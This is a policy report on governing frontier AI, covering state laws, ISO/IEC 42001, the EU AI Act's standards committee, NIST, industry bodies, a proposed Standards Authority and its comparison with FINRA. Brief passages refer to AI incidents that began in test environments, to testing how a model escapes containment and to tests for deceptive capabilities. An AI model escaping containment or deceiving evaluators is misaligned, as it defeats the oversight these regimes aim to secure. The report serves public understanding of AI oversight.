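But CSIS also found that bills mirroring industry practice became law while stricter ones failed, which fits the claim that the promises narrowed the laws. Legislators did not need many company frameworks before acting, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 when only a handful of companies had published one. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models, which would have been stricter than any of the state laws that followed.

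Still, the drafting records don't show officials using the promises as a reason to require less, as NHTSA did when it cited the carmakers' pledge in refusing to write a braking rule. Newsom objected to which models SB 1047 covered, and SB 53 was cut back in response to complaints from business groups. European negotiators never considered a shutdown power either, so the companies' promises aren't needed to explain why the first American laws lack one. Lobbying probably removed the stricter provisions and left the safety frameworks, which both sides could still accept.

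There is stronger evidence from the White House that voluntary agreements can forestall regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". The June order only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models. Five companies also had testing agreements with a federal center. CSIS doesn't claim that these agreements caused the retreat, but they gave the administration an alternative to a compulsory review.

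In the states, the companies' promises seem to have made it easier to pass a modest law instead of a strict one. They haven't locked in a weak requirement so far. Illinois added audits within a year, and California is now considering powers that go beyond SB 1047. But it took a series of alarming incidents to get that far, and by then the delay had already harmed the companies whose systems the models entered.

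Federal preemption could still make the early texts permanent. OpenAI has endorsed the three nearly identical state laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If Congress adopted the version that California and New York share and barred states from going further, no state could set the content of a framework or require an outside evaluator, and raising the standard would take another act of Congress.

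To protect its own minimum requirements, Illinois lets a company follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules only if that standard matches the state's requirements on risk assessment, audits and incident reporting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the equivalent clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. But a state can set such conditions only if Congress doesn't override its law.

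## The bodies writing AI standards

State laws on frontier AI rely partly on standards that legislators didn't write. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework. The law doesn't name any, so the effect of this requirement depends heavily on which standards exist and who wrote them.

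| Body | What it produces | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | International standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies vote | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards for the AI Act | National standards bodies vote, weighted by population | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites the standard |
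| NIST, the US federal standards agency | Guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST staff, after public comment | None by itself, but Texas gives some protection to companies that follow it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on industry practice | An organization that AI companies founded and fund | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test methods and best practice | Government staff | None |

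### Certifying procedures under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how an organization runs its AI work rather than how well any model behaves. An organization using the standard decides which activities it will cover, writes an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out. The organization then assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on people outside the organization, and decides how to address each risk. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the organization must justify leaving any out. Finally, the organization audits itself, and senior managers review the results.

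A company can hire a certification body to check all this. The auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and look for records showing that people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what they should be. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that advise patients whether to go to the hospital. One releases its chatbot only if it misses no more than 1% of emergencies, while the other accepts 10%. If both companies write down their limit, test against it, have a manager approve the result and keep a log of complaints, both could be certified, although one chatbot may miss ten times as many emergencies as the other. An auditor who thought 10% was reckless could question how the company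 had assessed the effect on patients, but couldn't point to a limit in the standard that it had broken.

A certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. A company could certify the division that sells its chatbot and leave out the one that trains and tests new models. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began in test environments, which such a certificate would not cover.

Procedures still have some value, because a company that lists its AI systems and knows who is responsible for each will probably find and fix faults sooner. But in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, certification had no discernible average effect on emissions or accidents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a similar long-term comparison.

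In 2019, when ISO's AI work was just beginning, Cihon argued that market pressure would lead companies to adopt standards for products but not for fundamental research, which is too far removed from anything customers buy. A hospital can refuse to buy a chatbot from an uncertified supplier, but customers have no such power over a company training a model it hasn't released.

### JTC 21 and the European AI Act

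The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or control machinery. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is writing the standards for these requirements. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.

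JTC 21 drafted a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, around the Act's legal duties rather than simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. It did so because the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a company using the international standard also considers risks to its own objectives. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

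The European standards should be stricter because they start from the law, but that doesn't guarantee a measurable result. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". If the standard sets a minimum, or at least a method for deriving one, two makers of the same kind of product will have to meet similar limits. If it lets each maker choose its own measure and threshold, the presumption of conformity will reward makers for documenting their choice, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

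Experts from companies, universities and other organizations write the drafts, and national standards bodies then vote on them. A draft passes if at least 55% of the national bodies voting support it and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. Abstentions don't count. A company has no vote in JTC 21, but it can sit on the national committee that decides how its country will vote, and a multinational can join several committees through its subsidiaries.

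Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, tried to measure corporate influence on JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025). It classified the committee's 143 members by employer and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. CEN and CENELEC describe their process as open and based on consensus, with national members casting the votes.

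Both descriptions can be accurate. Counting members doesn't show who wrote a clause or whose objections succeeded, and a consultant may have clients with opposing interests. A better study would follow a requirement through successive drafts and record who asked for each change. Still, civil society's 9% of the 143 is only about 13 people, and JTC 21 has five working groups, so they can hardly follow every draft closely even if nobody tries to exclude them.

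Experts' time is usually the main cost of taking part. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard, 46 weeks a year for three years, would cost their employer about €83,000 at €600 a day, before travel and membership fees. A large technology company can afford several such experts, while a small digital rights group might have to give up a campaign to pay for one. The EU subsidizes a few organizations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. They can comment on JTC 21's drafts but cannot vote.

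Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale, which poorly fits agents that can adapt and use new tools. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, before agents were widely used. Unless the committee has adjusted its drafts, some requirements could already be out of date when they take legal effect.

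### How late standards delayed the AI Act

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 30, 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products due in August 2027 |
| April 2025 | The deadline for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026 |
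| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | The EU's Council gives final approval to new dates: December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |

Most high-risk duties therefore start 16 months later than first planned, and those for AI in products such as machinery start 12 months later than planned. Legally, the Act could have applied without the standards, because companies can show compliance in other ways. But companies would have had to interpret words like "appropriate" themselves, and authorities would have had no agreed tests. The EU had postponed its security rules for radio equipment for the same reason.

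This gives a private committee considerable power over when a law takes effect. A company that dislikes the law and has experts on the committee could gain from slow progress. But the workload is enough to explain the delay, since the committee had two years to write standards on ten subjects for a fast-changing technology, and most of the people writing them had other jobs.

The faster procedure introduced in October 2025 allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to their working groups. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after one successful national vote instead of two, which would leave national bodies no formal chance to reject changes made after the first vote. The faster pace probably also favors organizations that can afford full-time staff.

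### NIST and its AI center

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, researches measurement and coordinates the government's work with standards bodies, but it doesn't regulate companies. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) lists guidelines and standards among the aims of its AI work, along with research, testing and putting best practices into use.

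NIST's main publication on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization using it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out whom a system could harm, tests for those harms and decides how to respond. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework doesn't specify how much risk an organization should accept.

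The framework is voluntary, but a state can give it legal weight. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk-management framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's text, which avoids the problem of citing a dated edition that kept OSHA's chemical limits at their 1968 levels. But the defense protects a company for having good procedures, even if they approved an unsafe product.

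NIST also houses the government's center for testing advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center evaluates models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's plans to test them before release. Its independence from the White House is shrinking. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move there and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

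Moving the officials might speed up decisions in an emergency. But companies and foreign governments may find it harder to trust a technical judgment from people who work so close to the president, particularly a judgment about a company that has quarreled with the administration.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum helps companies share safety research and information about threats, and it publishes reports on their practices. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, for example, describes how companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The forum presents the report as a snapshot of "emerging industry practices", since the methods are changing quickly.

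A description of current practice is useful to a new company or an official who has never seen such a test, but it is a poor source for a legal minimum because companies may all have the same gap. SB 53 still gives these reports some indirect legal weight, because a developer that must explain how it uses "industry-consensus best practices" could cite methods that it and its competitors described together.

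The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature. This is a good reason not to copy today's tests into a law that is hard to amend, but a weaker reason to have no limits, since a crude test can still show that a model is too dangerous to release.

### The British institute's plan for best practice

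Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body created in November 2023, has tested many frontier models before their release. On October 12, 2026, it announced that it would work with developers on best practice for building advanced AI. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The results of the institute's work with developers "could later inform formal technical standards", but the institute is not asking for compulsory requirements.

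This order of work has some advantages over starting with a standards committee. The institute's own staff test models, and it has no product to sell. It could try a way of containing a model during tests, learn how the model escapes and revise the method before anyone writes it into a standard. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides such a test.

The institute's weakness is that it depends on companies for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that it can't legally compel a company to share a model. Developers could reject a recommended practice they found too expensive and give the institute less access next time. In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails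 for growth* (2026). They include the lack of legal powers over model access, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous work.

The institute also works with counterparts abroad. In July 2026 an international network of ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on evaluating AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods would make results easier to compare between countries and could give ISO better-tested methods to start from.

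### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body of their own. The plan began with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published on July 14, 2026. Companies would submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and a new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computers and highly paid staff.

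The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans around the same time. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about the government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the FAA can ground an airplane.

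The companies first hoped for federal oversight, and the White House considered a version of Hassabis's plan. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

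The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain unsettled. Nobody has explained what would happen if a member released a model that had failed a test.

Leaving out the government also removes the second stage of Hassabis's plan, which would make testing a condition of selling AI in the United States. Three companies can agree to have their own models tested, but only a government can impose that condition. The voluntary stage was meant to be temporary, and the companies now have no clear way to end it.

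Other developers worry that such a body could harm them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. A $5 million test, for example, would be a minor expense for Google but could be a serious obstacle for a small competitor.

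Companies have used standards votes to exclude competitors. In 1980 American steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code. The proposal lost by four votes. A maker of plastic pipe sued under antitrust law and won, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' conduct as protected lobbying. The three AI companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give smaller developers a real say.

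The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). CAISSI's recent changes make his concern about White House control easier to understand. The plan that the three companies settled on would make the Authority independent of the government, but its independence from the companies would depend on its funding and board.

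### What FINRA has and the AI plan lacks

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but it operates under federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its important rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

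| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary |
| Money | Mostly members' fees and fines | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not settled |
| Access to information | Can demand documents and testimony | Not settled |
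| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not settled |

FINRA can fine brokers because federal law generally requires them to belong to it, and most firms that leave or are expelled can no longer do business with the public. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty to date, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. An AI company facing a similar penalty from a voluntary body could resign and continue selling its models.

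FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one has little effect on its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the Authority's costs, it would lose a third of its income by expelling one. A company might be able to soften a standard just by threatening to leave.

Strong powers haven't prevented serious failures. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud. It failed to stop him, partly because staff doubted that they had authority over the offshore certificates he was selling. The SEC had also missed chances to stop him. An AI standards body could face similar doubts about its authority if its rules covered only released models and a company had a dangerous model it hadn't released.

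The evidence on ordinary misconduct is more mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public records to follow American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA doesn't keep every bad adviser out, but it lets anyone look up an adviser's record, and the study was possible only because that data is public. Nothing reported about the Authority suggests that it would publish a similar record for each AI company.

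FINRA's power to expel also has legal limits. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private body shut down a business without government review. If Congress ever made membership of an AI authority mandatory, it would probably have to provide for similar review of expulsions.

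The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* questions whether industry funding would work without a clearer separation of tasks. It compares AI companies that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting AI companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. FINRA doesn't separate funding this way, but the SEC checks its rules. The Authority has no such supervisor, so it needs the separation more.

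The council also points out that FINRA has never had to examine something that was itself a national security secret, whereas an AI tester might discover a new way to attack a power grid. The tester would need to protect that finding from spies, and the more it kept secret, the less the public could judge its work. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton has experience in both securities regulation and intelligence, as a former SEC chairman and the current director of national intelligence.

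### Rules for the auditors

An auditor can be formally independent and still have a reason to please the client. Suppose one firm offers to spend eight weeks testing an AI company's controls for $400,000, and another offers a one-week review of its documents for $50,000. If both reviews lead to the same kind of certificate, the company has little reason to choose the first. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful auditors from careless competitors. Established audit firms would gain from such rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

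A field experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how accurately they report. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants over two years. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

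Better incentives could make the Gujarat auditors' reports more accurate because the auditors had a numerical limit to check, which AI auditors often lack. Paying AI auditors from a central fund might stop them from ignoring violations, but it wouldn't make a vague rule easier to check.

Financial auditing offers other rules to copy. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies, and barred those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. For AI, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025, a standard on the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It should reduce the number of certificates issued carelessly, though certificates will still cover only procedures.

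The Standards Authority would do part of this work by certifying auditors. But if the audited companies controlled the Authority, an auditor that reported an embarrassing failure could lose its certification as well as its client. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors may also pass before the Authority exists.
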